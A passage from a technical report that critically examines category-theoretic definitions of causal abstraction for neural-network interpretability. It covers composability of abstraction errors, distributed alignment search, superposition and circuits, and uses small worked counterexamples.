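Neither diagram uses a box twice, but they give different probabilities of cancer. Let X be smoking and Y be cancer, with the same probabilities as before, 0.1 for non-smokers and 0.3 for smokers. Suppose a quarter of people smoke. If we set X to "smoker", the left diagram gives a 0.3 chance of cancer. The right one gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15 whatever we set X to, because it computes Y from the original distribution of X instead of the value we set.

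The permitted diagrams do not form a category, although Englberger and Dhami call them one. One permitted diagram samples X, and another keeps a given X and samples an independent second copy. Each contains c_X once, but their composite contains it twice, so the composite is not permitted. Lorenz and Tull restore uniqueness by keeping only the diagrams that come from opening variables in the full causal model, with every box leading to some output. These diagrams don't form a category either, so Lorenz and Tull treat them as a list of queries.

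The error matters because Englberger and Dhami use the proposition to prove their main result, Theorem 3.1. The theorem is that their definition is equivalent to the usual one, which requires all interventional distributions to match. It is false even after the repair. In Lorenz and Tull's counterexample, a variable Z never varies and feeds both X and Y, much as two neurons might share a constant input. If Z is always 1, with X = 2Z and Y = 3Z, the high-level model drops Z and has X = 2 and Y = 3. The two models agree under every intervention on X and Y, so this is a constructive abstraction.

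The categorical definition also needs a functor, which must send the high-level box for X to "produce Z, then compute X", and the box for Y to "produce Z, then compute Y". Placed side by side, these two diagrams contain the box for Z twice, while the low-level model contains it once and copies the result. The numbers are equal because Z is constant, but the functor acts on diagrams, where the box for Z is only a label, so the combined diagram and the low-level one count as different. The repaired definition captures only what Lorenz and Tull call mechanism-level abstractions, which meet certain extra conditions on the graph.

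The theorem also fails in the other direction because the definition does not require alignment maps to reach every high-level value, a point Lorenz and Tull mention only in parentheses. Englberger and Dhami infer that the maps reach every value from the agreement of the distributions, but this does not follow for values with probability zero. Suppose that A can only be 0 in the low-level model, while in the high-level model it can be 0 or 1 but is always 0 unless someone intervenes. The definition then does not constrain what happens to A's children when we set A to 1. Beckers and Halpern had already described this gap in 2018. They added a switch to a model, left it permanently on, and let the model behave arbitrarily with the switch off. They fixed the problem by requiring the map between states to reach every high-level state.

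No corrected version of Englberger and Dhami's 2025 paper seems to have appeared, as the preprint record lists only the original of 6 October 2025. Their August 2026 conference paper, *One Model to Rule Them All*, defines abstractions by surjective maps that commute with interventions, which supplies the missing requirement on values.

Advocates and sceptics can both use this case. Proposition 2.1 made an exact claim about diagrams, so a single extra diagram refuted it, and the repair changed one clause. The correction also separated two notions that Englberger and Dhami had treated as one, which gave researchers a new condition to check. But the formalism did not prevent the error, and in one respect caused it. The ordinary formula for an interventional distribution, which Englberger and Dhami print in the proposition itself, multiplies the mechanisms of the variables that the intervention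 does not set. Setting X removes its mechanism from the formula, so that mechanism cannot sample X again.

### An explicit definition that was too loose

Exact transformations provide a direct test of the third premise, because Rubenstein and colleagues' definition required the modeller to state every choice. Unrelated models could still count as abstractions of each other under that definition.

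Beckers and Halpern found the flaw by testing the definition on small cases where the right answer was obvious. Finding and repairing it took only sets, functions and probabilities.

A categorical restatement does not remove the flaw. Lorenz and Tull show that their version of exact transformations is a special case of upward abstraction, which translates low-level queries into high-level ones. They require surjective maps but let the modeller freely choose how to translate interventions. One of Beckers and Halpern's counterexamples therefore still applies. With suitably restricted interventions, the model in which X2 copies X1 and the model in which the two variables are independent are still upward abstractions of each other. Lorenz and Tull reply, correctly, with the general point that a notion of abstraction is only as strong as its set of queries, but Beckers and Halpern's examples had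 already shown this.

### Whether strong abstractions are constructive

Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that strong abstractions, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions, are always constructive. In a strong abstraction, the map between states determines which interventions correspond, and every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart. A low-level intervention translates to "set Y to y" if the states compatible with it map onto exactly the high-level states in which Y is y. If they map onto all the high-level states, it translates to "do nothing". If Beckers and Halpern are right, the separate groups of variables follow from the other requirements. This would help to explain why constructive abstraction is, according to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), the most common type.

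One of their examples makes the conjecture plausible. The low-level model has an object's mass, velocity and height, and the high-level model has its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on mass, so the groups of low-level variables overlap. If we fix only the mass, a suitable velocity and height can still produce any pair of energies, so fixing the mass translates to "do nothing" in the high-level model. Yet doubling the mass doubles both energies if velocity and height stay the same. The overlap prevents the abstraction from being strong.

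The same reasoning shows a mistake in Beckers and Halpern's own paper, which lists as constructive an example whose high-level variables are averages of real-valued low-level variables. Fixing just one of the variables in an average changes the average, but this intervention too translates to "do nothing", because the other variables can still bring the average to any value. By their definition, the abstraction is therefore not strong. Ordinary notation did not prevent this mistake. Lorenz and Tull's definition of constructive abstraction avoids the problem because it compares only interventions on whole groups.

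Englberger and Dhami claim to have counterexamples to the conjecture, but they do not check them against the definition of a strong abstraction. In the first, two concepts lie along perpendicular directions that are not aligned with two neurons. Setting one concept and leaving the other free does not correspond to setting any neuron, so this high-level intervention has no low-level counterpart and the abstraction is not strong. In the second, three concepts share a two-dimensional space. If the concepts are linear functions of the neurons, they cannot take every combination of values, so this is not an abstraction at all in Beckers and Halpern's sense.

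Lorenz and Tull are more careful. Their version of strong abstraction allows more general low-level interventions, such as setting a direction, and under that version no groups need exist. They say this doesn't answer the original conjecture.

A small example answers the question, at least without the technical conditions. The low-level model has two slots, Y1 and Y2, and a flag F, all binary. When F is 0, the first slot holds item 1 and the second holds item 2; when F is 1, the items are swapped. The items' values, x1 and x2, and the flag's usual value come from outside the model. The high-level model has only the two items, X1 and X2, with no arrow between them.

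| Low-level intervention | Items afterwards | High-level translation |
|---|---|---|
| Set F to 0 or 1 | (x1, x2) | Do nothing |
| Set F to 0 and Y1 to y | (y, x2) | Set X1 to y |
| Set F to 1 and Y1 to y | (x1, y) | Set X2 to y |
| Set Y1 to y | Depends on F | None |

Three binary variables allow 27 interventions, including "do nothing". 21 of them have a translation, and the models agree on all 21 for all outside values. Every high-level intervention has a counterpart, so the abstraction is strong. But each item depends on all three low-level variables, so the map between states doesn't match any division of those variables into separate groups. The unqualified conjecture is therefore false. Beckers and Halpern never specified the technical conditions, so a qualified version could still be true, but it would have to rule out flags like this one.

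The flag example, which uses only do-interventions, also appears to contradict a remark by Lorenz and Tull. They write, without proof, that restricting their version of strong abstraction to low-level do-interventions makes it equivalent to finding a division into groups.

### Directions that mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction in activation space can change a network's output in the predicted way even though the network does not normally use that direction. They reported examples from experiments on trained language models, both when completing a sentence with the right name and when recalling facts.

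A variant of the adding network shows how this can happen. It has four hidden neurons:

h1 = A + B,  h2 = 0,  h3 = A + B,  h4 = C,  output = 2·h2 + h3 + h4.

The network uses h3 to carry the sum of the first two digits to the output. Neuron h1 has no effect on the output, and h2 is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but never varies. If we patch the direction (h1 + h2)/√2 with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the sum A + B is 6 higher on the source, and the patch splits this difference equally between h1 and h2. The hidden state changes from (3, 0, 3, 3) to (6, 3, 3, 3), and the output is 2·3 + 3 + 3 = 12, as the high-level model predicts. Patching h1 or h2 alone leaves the output at 6, so the combined patch works only because it transfers part of the difference in h1 to h2.

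In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, objected that intuitive explanations can also count as illusions by this standard. They attributed the cases in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The original adding network supports the first objection. Its output depends only on h1, yet the correct direction, (h1 + h2)/2, includes h2. If we remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch gives 15 instead of 12, so such a test would reject a good explanation.

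The categorical definitions would not have settled the dispute, as the four-neuron network shows. Let u = (h1 + h2)/√2 and w = (h1 − h2)/√2, so the output is √2(u − w) + h3 + h4. If we set u, the terms for w and h3 cancel, leaving √2·u + C. With the alignment map τ_S(u) = √2·u, this equals S + K for every value of u. The consistency equation therefore holds for all the do-queries, and the misleading direction u gives a constructive abstraction of the rotated network. h3 also gives one. Interchange queries do not distinguish u from h3 either, because the network itself produces each patched value of u.

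The more promising distinction is whether the whole patched hidden state also occurs on an ordinary input. In the original adding network it does. In the four-neuron network it never does, because h2 is 0 on every ordinary input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from a network's usual states into harmless ones and ones that activate dormant pathways, and offers a training loss to reduce the harmful ones. None of this needs category theory. A related puzzle remains for causal abstraction, whether or not it is defined categorically. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which causes the output, and argues that causal abstraction does not reproduce this difference. In the four-neuron network, h1 and h3 are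 also always equal on ordinary inputs, and of the two, only h3 affects the output.

Lorenz and Tull's stricter, mechanism-level notion does separate the two directions in this network. If we match S with h3, the network computes the output from h3, h4 and a constant, just as the high-level model computes O from S and K. If we match S with u, the output also depends on w and h3, which depend on the digits, so no part of the network matches the high-level mechanism. But most layers of a trained network probably have leftover directions that carry information from input to output, in which case the strict condition would reject nearly every match between a variable and a single direction, including useful ones. Makelov, Wu and their colleagues would still have had to decide whether an explanation must match how a network computes its answer or only the effects of changing an intermediate value.

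## Whether abstractions and their errors compose

Advocates of category theory also claim composability, which can mean three things. The first is that exact abstractions chain, so if M describes L and H describes M, then H describes L. The second is that the errors of approximate abstractions add up in a controlled way. The third, and most ambitious, is that explanations of separate parts of a network combine into an explanation of the whole. The third would be the most useful to interpretability researchers, but most of the theorems concern the first two.

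### Chaining exact abstractions

Suppose that τ₁ and ω₁ translate the states and interventions of a network L into those of a middle model M, and that τ₂ and ω₂ do the same from M to a simpler model H. Write L(i) for the state of L under an intervention i. Then

τ₂(τ₁(L(i))) = τ₂(M(ω₁(i))) = H(ω₂(ω₁(i))).

The first equality holds because M is an abstraction of L, and the second because H is an abstraction of M. So H is an abstraction of L, at least for every intervention that both steps can translate. If both abstractions are constructive, we get the group for a variable of H by merging the groups of the M variables it stands for, and the merged groups still don't overlap.

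For example, let L be the rotated adding network, M the person's procedure, and H a model that records only whether each number is odd or even. Setting u to 9√2 in the network corresponds to setting S to 9 in the procedure, which corresponds to setting S to "odd" in H. If the third digit is 3, H predicts an even output, and the network outputs 12.

As string diagrams, read from bottom to top, the proof looks like this:

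```
      |               |               |
    [ τ₂ ]          [ τ₂ ]          [ Q_H ]
      |               |               |
    [ τ₁ ]     =    [ Q_M ]    =    [ τ₂ ]
      |               |               |
    [ Q_L ]         [ τ₁ ]          [ τ₁ ]
      |               |               |
```

Each equals sign moves a query past one alignment map. The diagram has the same two steps as the equation, and Lorenz and Tull's proof reads only "Straightforward to verify". Their downward abstractions translate queries from H to M and then from M to L, so every query of H has a counterpart at each level, which removes the need to check that the translations are defined. The diagram presents the result clearly, but the result was already known. Rubenstein and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact transformations compose, and Beckers and Halpern proved it for a stricter notion.

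### Distributed alignment search as a chain

Chaining abstractions is useful for interpretability mainly because it explains distributed alignment search, whose result is a change of coordinates followed by a second abstraction. To define the composite, Lorenz and Tull have to specify how setting a new coordinate changes the original neurons.

Write F for the single function into which they pack all the network's mechanisms, and ρ for the invertible change of coordinates, so that the rotated network has the function ρ ∘ F ∘ ρ⁻¹. Besides a graph without cycles, they require that ρ keeps inputs separate from the other variables. Setting a group G of new coordinates to a value p then changes the original network's function from F to

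ρ⁻¹ ∘ set(G = p) ∘ ρ ∘ F,

where set(G = p) overwrites the coordinates in G and leaves the others alone. Lorenz and Tull call this a distributed do-intervention. If p is the value that the network computes on another input, it is a distributed interchange intervention, the kind that distributed alignment search uses.

In the adding network, if we overwrite u with 9√2, keep v = √2·C and change back, we get

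h1 = 9 + C,  h2 = 9 − C.

These are the neurons' new mechanisms. On the input (1, 2, 3) they give 12 and 6, the same hidden state as in the patching experiment. The constructive abstraction from the rotated network to the procedure then translates u = 9√2 into S = 9.

Lorenz and Tull call the composite an "iso-constructive abstraction", or an "iso-interchange abstraction" if the second step covers only interchange interventions. The definition describes the result of a successful search, but not how to carry one out. It also permits any invertible ρ that meets the two requirements. Researchers have to restrict ρ further, because unrestricted alignment maps can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

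In a footnote, Lorenz and Tull write that earlier work introduced distributed interchange interventions without deriving their form or defining a matching notion of abstraction. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues contradicts most of this. It defines the "bijective translation" of a model by the same formula, ρ ∘ F ∘ ρ⁻¹, with τ in place of ρ. For every do-intervention on the new variables, it constructs the corresponding change to the old mechanisms, which is the formula above in different symbols. It proves that the translation is an exact transformation and remarks that exact transformations compose. Geiger and colleagues don't name the composite, but they describe translating the low-level model first and aligning it afterwards. Lorenz and Tull almost certainly used a version with this material, since they cite the paper's Definitions 25 and 31 by number and the bijective translation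 is Definition 28.

Their derivation avoids an error in Geiger and colleagues' 2025 definition of a distributed interchange intervention. As printed, the definition takes the source values from the original network, which does not contain the new variables. The values have to come from the translated network, as in Lorenz and Tull's derivation, although they don't mention the error. The error did not affect any experiments, because distributed alignment search has always rotated the source's activations before swapping them.

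### Errors that add up

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so in practice how errors combine matters more than whether exact abstractions compose. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) argue that if two abstractions each have a small error, the error of applying one after the other should have a bound that depends only on those two errors.

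The objects of their category are causal models with finitely many variables and values, whose mechanisms may be random. A process from one model to another has three parts. The first assigns every low-level variable to a high-level one, leaving none out. The second is a measurement function for each high-level variable, which serves as the alignment map. The third is an "intervention kernel", which selects, possibly at random, a low-level way to carry out each high-level intervention. For instance, if doctors change a patient's total cholesterol only by prescribing certain diets, the kernel describes the mixtures of the two kinds of cholesterol that those diets produce.

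To find the error of such a process, we choose high-level variables and the values to set them to. We then compare the distribution the high-level model predicts with the one we get by carrying out the intervention in the low-level model and measuring the result. The error is the largest distance between the two distributions over all choices. Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a fair coin decides which of two distributions to draw a value from, this distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the value gives about the coin. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same value.

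Let L, M and H now stand for the functions from interventions to distributions in the three models, with measurement functions τ₁ and τ₂ and intervention kernels κ₁ and κ₂. If the first step has error e and the second has error e′, then

d(M, τ₁Lκ₁) ≤ e and d(H, τ₂Mκ₂) ≤ e′.

Applying κ₂ before and τ₂ after both sides of the first comparison cannot increase the distance between them, so τ₂Mκ₂ and τ₂τ₁Lκ₁κ₂ are also at most e apart. Since H and τ₂Mκ₂ are at most e′ apart, the triangle inequality bounds the composite error, the distance between H and τ₂τ₁Lκ₁κ₂, by e + e′. For example, errors of 0.05 and 0.03 give a composite error of at most 0.08.

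The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and does not grow under further processing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, violates the triangle inequality. In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room, and all three variables range from 1 to 100. M is the full model, M′ removes the second air conditioner's effect on the temperature, and M″ removes the first one's as well. With both air conditioners set to 100, the comparisons come out as follows:

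| Comparison | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|
| M with M′ | 0.22 |
| M′ with M″ | 0.39 |
| M with M″ | 1.52 |

The divergence between M and M″ is more than twice the sum of the divergences for the two steps. This is because the divergence weights each discrepancy by its probability in the reference model. By the models' definitions, the chance of a temperature of 4 or more is about 17% in M, 3.5% in M′ and 0.035% in M″. The very low chance in M″ adds little to its divergence from M′, where such temperatures are already rare, but a lot to its divergence from M. (Rischel and Weichwald also write that the chance of a temperature above 1 in M″ is 0.01%, but their definitions give about 1.2%.) Rischel and Weichwald prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, however small the divergences of the individual steps. With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22,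 and the composite has an error of 0.37, which is within the bound of 0.42 given by their sum.

With other measures, a later map can increase the error. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's 2019 measure of approximate abstraction depends on a chosen distance between outcomes, such as the difference between two temperatures. If the second alignment map multiplies every difference by 10, an error of 0.05 in the first step becomes 0.5, and adding the second step's error of 0.03 gives a bound of 0.53. Rischel and Weichwald note that errors still add for such measures if no map increases distances.

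The proof uses only two inequalities and is just as short without category theory. The question wasn't entirely new either, since Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had already discussed combining approximations with abstractions. But Rischel and Weichwald turned composability into a requirement that a modeller can check before choosing an error measure, and their example shows what goes wrong without that check. This new checkable condition is a practical gain, and category theory deserves part of the credit because the requirement comes naturally from the categorical view. The paper also belongs to a line of work that started from a definition of Rischel's and later led to algorithms for learning abstractions.

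The bound is much less useful for neural networks, because a forward pass is deterministic. If the intervention kernels are also deterministic and we set all the inputs, each model predicts a single state, and the distance between the two predictions is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. One wrong prediction in a million then makes the error 1. For two imperfect steps the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. Random kernels help only a little. If the high-level model assigns probability 1 to one outcome, a distance of 0.05 means that about 99.5% of the kernel's choices must produce that outcome.

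### Interchange-intervention accuracy over two steps

Interpretability researchers usually report an average, the interchange-intervention accuracy, instead of a worst case. Determining whether averages compose requires a separate calculation, which is original to this report and not taken from Rischel and Weichwald or Geiger and colleagues.

Suppose that M correctly predicts the network's output on 95% of swaps, and H correctly predicts M's output on 90% of swaps. Whenever both predictions are correct, the equation for chaining applies and H also correctly predicts the network's output. H can therefore be wrong about the network on at most 5% + 10% = 15% of swaps, so the composite's accuracy is at least 85%. It is also at most 95%, because on at least 10% − 5% = 5% of swaps, M's output matches the network's but H's prediction of M's output is wrong.

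This holds only if the 90% refers to the swaps that the first step produces, in the same proportions. Otherwise it can fail, as in this example with the adding network. The network matches the person's procedure on every swap when patched along the right direction. Let H be a faulty version of the procedure that gives the wrong output whenever S is between 5 and 13. If we test H against the procedure by setting S to each of its 19 values equally often, H is right 10 times out of 19, or 53%. But in an interchange intervention with a random source, S is the sum of two random digits, and 70 of the 100 pairs of digits have a sum between 5 and 13. H therefore matches the network on only 30% of swaps, although the first step was perfect and the second scored 53%.

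Using the same bases and sources in both tests solves this problem. But anyone who can do that can also compare the network's outputs with H's predictions directly, with almost no extra computation. Rischel and Weichwald wanted a bound because scientists often cannot compare a model with reality, only with an earlier model that they trust. In interpretability, the low-level model is the network itself, and researchers can run it as often as their computing resources allow. The bound on accuracy is therefore useful mostly for combining published results when the original swaps are no longer available. It also weakens quickly: for ten steps with 95% accuracy each, it guarantees only 50% overall.

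### From explanations of parts to an explanation of the whole

Suppose one team explains how the first half of a network computes S and K from the digits, and another explains how the second half computes the output from S and K. If both explanations are exact and both teams use the same alignment maps for S and K, the two combine into an exact explanation of the whole network, because consistency carries over to chains.

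Two accounts can fail to compose even when they use the same variable names. In the four-neuron adding network from the dispute about misleading directions, h1 and h3 both equal A + B, but only h3 affects the output. The first team could find S in h1 and the second could find S in h3, and each would have a correct account of its own half. Together, the accounts predict that patching h1 from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) changes the output to 12, but the output stays at 6. A string diagram shows the mismatch, because the first account ends with a wire for h1 and the second begins with a wire for h3. The ordinary definition of constructive abstraction also shows it, because it gives S a single group of neurons and a single alignment map.

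Approximate explanations are harder to compose, because if the first half sometimes gets S wrong, it passes on values that the second team may never have tested. Rischel and Weichwald's inequalities bound the worst-case error. If we approximate two processes that run in sequence, the error of the whole is at most the sum of the two separate errors. To combine average accuracies, the second team would have to test its explanation on the values that the first half actually produces, errors included. Each half may also depend on information that the other team left out, such as activity in directions that neither explanation mentions.

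Rischel and Weichwald mention specialists who each simplify a different part of a large model, but they treat each simplification as a transformation of the whole model and measure its error across the whole model. Lorenz and Tull represent parts more explicitly, but all their equations are exact. They acknowledge that approximate abstraction is important for machine learning in practice, but leave it to future work. Neither framework has a theorem that uses the average accuracies of separately tested explanations to bound the accuracy of the joined explanation on a trained network. Researchers who join two partial explanations therefore still have to test the result on the whole network.

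## Whether one definition covers the cases interpretability needs

Advocates also claim that one definition of abstraction could replace the many that researchers have proposed for different purposes. Lorenz and Tull keep the consistency equation fixed and change only the queries, which are the questions on which the two models have to agree. Englberger and Dhami try to bring in ideas specific to neural networks, including superposition, sparse autoencoders and circuits.

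### Four notions from one equation

Lorenz and Tull recover four existing notions of abstraction by choosing different queries:

| Notion | Queries | What a tester has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Any chosen list of particular interventions | The output under each listed intervention that has a translation |
| Constructive abstraction | Open any set of high-level variables | Every value of the matching low-level groups, on every input |
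| Interchange abstraction | Fill the opened variables with values computed on source inputs | Every combination of base and source inputs |
| Counterfactual abstraction | Several interventions at once, under the same background conditions | The joint distribution of the results, not just each result separately |

Exact transformation is the least demanding definition. It translates only the complete input and the complete output, so no high-level variable needs its own group of neurons.

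Constructive abstraction does need groups, and the models have to agree whatever values we put into them, including values that the network never produces. Interchange abstraction leaves those values out. Suppose that the adding network in its rewritten form, where s = A + B and k = C, output min(s, 18) + k instead of s + k. Two digits never add up to more than 18, so every interchange intervention would still match the person's procedure. But setting s to 25 on an input that ends in 3 would give 21, while the procedure gives 28. This failure matters to someone who plans to control the network by pushing s to extreme values, but not to someone who only wants to know how the network adds digits.

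Counterfactual abstraction matters when a model contains hidden randomness. Suppose U is a hidden coin toss. In one model Y equals U whatever X is, and in another Y equals U when X is 0 and the opposite of U when X is 1. Under either setting of X, Y is a fair coin toss in both models, so no do-query can distinguish them. A counterfactual query can, because it compares Y under both settings of X with the same U. The two values of Y are always equal in the first model and always different in the second. In a neural network the input corresponds to U, and researchers can hold it fixed and run the network again. If a constructive abstraction holds on every input, the counterfactual queries therefore agree too, and this row of the table adds no new test for a forward pass.

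The unification saves some work because a general theorem needs only one proof. For example, Lorenz and Tull show once that a downward abstraction yields an upward one when we plug in particular values, then apply the result to constructive, interchange and counterfactual abstraction.

Lorenz and Tull's exact transformations differ slightly from the original ones. Earlier definitions require the translation of interventions to preserve order. For example, an intervention that sets both S and K extends one that sets only S, so the translation of the first must extend the translation of the second. Lorenz and Tull drop this requirement and discuss it in an appendix, where they suggest a stronger requirement that translating two successive interventions should give the same result as translating their combination. They also require alignment maps to reach every high-level value, which Rubenstein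 and colleagues did not. Both changes are defensible, but a theorem about the new version doesn't automatically apply to the old one.

The idea of varying the queries didn't come from category theory either. Xia and Bareinboim had already defined a form of consistency relative to a chosen set of counterfactual queries, and Lorenz and Tull cite it as a special case. The consistency equation can be written briefly in ordinary notation for any set of queries, not just do-queries, so anyone could have drawn up the table from it, although the table appeared in the categorical paper.

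### Three concepts in two dimensions

In a causal model, a joint value of two variables is normally a pair, one value for each. Englberger and Dhami express this by requiring the functor to preserve products. When concepts lie along perpendicular directions that do not match the neurons, a reversible change of coordinates converts the pair into the activations. They describe superposition as a more serious failure, in which only a one-way map from combinations of concepts to activations remains. They call a functor with such one-way maps "lax".

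Their example has three concepts in a two-dimensional space, all of which affect an output Y. They don't choose specific directions, so let us space them 120 degrees apart. If the concepts have values a, b and c, the activation is

a·(1, 0) + b·(−1/2, √3/2) + c·(−1/2, −√3/2).

The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to a, b and c doesn't change the activation. For example, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give (0, 0). This makes "set the first concept to 1" ambiguous at (0, 0), because the intervention moves the activation to (1, 0) if all three concepts were 0 but leaves it at (0, 0) if they were all 1.

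The same ambiguity causes trouble for the categorical description. A Markov category lets us keep the first of three variables and discard the other two, and the functor has to interpret this as a way of reading the first concept from the activation. Under the standard rules for lax functors, if discarding still means forgetting a value, the reading has to return the original value of a. At (0, 0) it would have to return both 0 and 1. So the example does not fit the standard rules, and Englberger and Dhami do not say which weaker rules they intend.

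In their account, a sparse autoencoder searches for a natural transformation from the network to a model that does preserve products, which means it tries to give each concept a separate variable again. This categorical description captures the method's purpose but omits sparsity, the assumption about which concepts occur together that makes the method possible. If the concepts are never negative and at least one of them is always 0, each activation comes from exactly one combination, because only one shift of a, b and c together makes the smallest 0.

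The description also doesn't account for reconstruction error. For example, a simple encoder might project the activation onto each of the three directions and replace negative results with 0. The decoder then multiplies each direction by the encoder's output for it and adds the results.

| Concepts | Activation | Encoder's readings | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
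| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

One active concept comes through perfectly, two come through at half strength, and three disappear. (The last reconstruction is perfect even though all three readings are wrong.) Training has to weigh such errors against each other. A typical sparse autoencoder minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the readings),

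where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and λ sets the penalty for using features. Englberger and Dhami mention neither the error nor the penalty, and their equation either holds exactly or fails.

Without these terms, the search has useless solutions. Suppose we require only that the new model give the same Y as the network. We can then map the activation (h1, h2) to the triple (h1, h2, 0) and let the new model compute Y from the first two numbers, as the network does. The equation for Y holds exactly, but we have only renamed the neurons. To rule this out, we would have to require the three variables to match the three concepts, which is impossible for unrestricted concepts. The categorical account names the problem that sparse autoencoders address, but it would not help anyone train an autoencoder or tell a good one from a bad one.

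### Circuits in a slice category

In interpretability, a circuit is a part of a network that performs a particular task. Englberger and Dhami describe circuits using a category whose objects are causal models and whose morphisms are abstractions, which run from the more detailed model to the simpler one. They represent the task as a model T with two variables, an input and an output. The slice category over T contains every model that has T as an abstraction and so performs the task. A circuit is then a morphism F → F′ in the slice category, where F is the network and F′ is a submodel that still performs the task.

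This definition does not favour small or informative circuits. The whole network qualifies as a circuit of itself, and so does T, which is only a table of correct answers.

Englberger and Dhami's submodels also differ from the ones circuit researchers usually test. When they delete a variable, they connect its parents directly to its child, which takes over the deleted computation. Circuit researchers typically switch a component off, for example by setting it to zero, and check whether the network still works. In the four-neuron adding network, the output is 2·h2 + h3 + h4, and h3 carries A + B. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. Deleting h3 by the categorical rule gives 2·h2 + (A + B) + h4, which is still 6, while setting h3 to zero gives 3. So under their rule, a submodel without h3 still counts as performing the task, even though the network uses h3 to carry A + B.

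### Grouping by shared effects or shared causes

Englberger and Dhami draw a more useful distinction between two definitions. The main one merges values of a variable that have the same effect on its children, and the reversed one merges values if the variable's parents influence only which group the value falls in. They call the reversed version "effect-focused", but it is easier to think of as grouping by shared causes.

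The example is a campaign that can show advertisements to 100 voters, but two voters and one advertisement are enough to show how it works. Suppose the two voters decide independently, and the advertisement raises voter 1's probability of voting yes from 1/2 to 3/4 and voter 2's from 1/4 to 1/2.

| | Nobody votes yes | Only voter 1 | Only voter 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the advertisement | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
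| With the advertisement | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The advertisement changes the total number of yes votes. But if exactly one person votes yes, the probability that it was voter 1 is 3/4 whether or not the advertisement runs. Grouping by shared causes therefore lets us record just the total, even though the voters have different initial leanings. This works because the advertisement triples each voter's odds of voting yes. For independent voters, "equally affected" has to mean that the advertisement multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

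If voter 1's vote instead counts double, "only voter 1" and "only voter 2" have different effects on the result. We then can't merge them if we group by shared effects, but we still can if we group by shared causes. The merged model correctly predicts the campaign's average effect, but it can't predict what happens if someone forces voter 2 alone to vote yes.

Interpretability researchers usually want to predict downstream effects, which are what patching tests. Grouping by shared causes also merges few values in a forward pass, because the pass is deterministic. The definition lets the input influence only which group a value falls in, so two inputs can't produce different values in the same group. We can avoid this restriction by grouping the inputs too and treating the choice within each input group as random, but Englberger and Dhami do not develop this case for networks.

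### Quantum circuits

Lorenz and Tull, who work at the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, also extend their definition to quantum circuits. The main obstacle is that an unknown quantum state can't be copied, so a circuit can't in general report a variable and also pass it on to the next step. They therefore define new versions of opening a wire and of interchange interventions, and allow swaps only for groups of variables that don't influence one another. One example is an imagined circuit that guesses where a photograph was taken by working out the weather, the type of road and the country. They warn that forcing a circuit to match a classical explanation could remove the quantum effects that made it worth using. The extension doesn't help with ordinary neural networks, but it shows that their definition works without copying, which is hard to achieve in ordinary notation for causal models.

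### Approximate explanations and cycles

Most trained networks match an algorithm only approximately, and Lorenz and Tull leave approximate abstraction to future work. Under an exact definition, an explanation that correctly predicts 99% of interchange interventions fails just as one that predicts 10% does. Geiger and colleagues define approximate transformations without category theory, and they use interchange-intervention accuracy to measure how closely an algorithm fits a network, which they call graded faithfulness. Rischel and Weichwald's category allows errors, but its worst-case measure is of little use for deterministic networks.

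Adding approximation to Lorenz and Tull's framework would take more than a small change to the definition, because moving an alignment map through a chain of processes requires exact equality at every step.

Cycles are another gap. Suppose an explanation assigns one high-level variable, X, to neurons in layers 1 and 3 of a network, and another, Y, to neurons in layer 2. Layer 1 feeds layer 2, which feeds layer 3, so X and Y influence each other. The explanation contains a cycle even though the network does not. Geiger and colleagues point out that abstraction generally creates cycles, and they allow for them by treating a causal model as a set of equations that may have one solution, several or none. For example, they simplify bubble sort, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, to a cyclic model whose solutions include every sorted list.

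The restriction to models without cycles also limits which directions Lorenz and Tull can treat as variables. Suppose that a neuron h copies the input x, and a neuron g in the next layer copies h. If we change to the coordinates p = h + g and q = h − g, the new mechanisms are

p = x + (p + q)/2,  q = x − (p + q)/2.

Each coordinate is now one of its own parents, so their definition rules out this change of coordinates, even though the equations have exactly one solution, p = 2x and q = 0. Distributed alignment search normally rotates a single layer, where a coordinate can't become its own parent, so the restriction matters mainly for features spread over several layers.

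Lorenz and Tull object that Geiger and colleagues use the weakest possible notion of a cyclic model, one that requires neither a unique solution nor well-defined probabilities. They are right that it is hard to allow cycles and general interventions while excluding contradictory models. They suggest building on a categorical operation called a trace, which feeds a process's output back into its input. Englberger and Dhami also suggest cyclic models for future work.

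### Whether a common language helps researchers choose

A defender can reply that the general definition was never meant to replace work on particular cases. Lorenz and Tull present it as a language for comparing notions of abstraction. Anyone who uses it has to specify the queries, so a reader can see whether two papers that both report a causal abstraction tested the same thing.

This argument is reasonable, and the table of four notions supports it. For a deterministic network whose variables each have their own group of neurons or directions, the main decision the table leaves open is whether an explanation must also hold for values that the network never produces. Researchers can state this choice in the language, but to make it they also need to know what they will use the explanation for and how the network behaves when they force it into unusual states.

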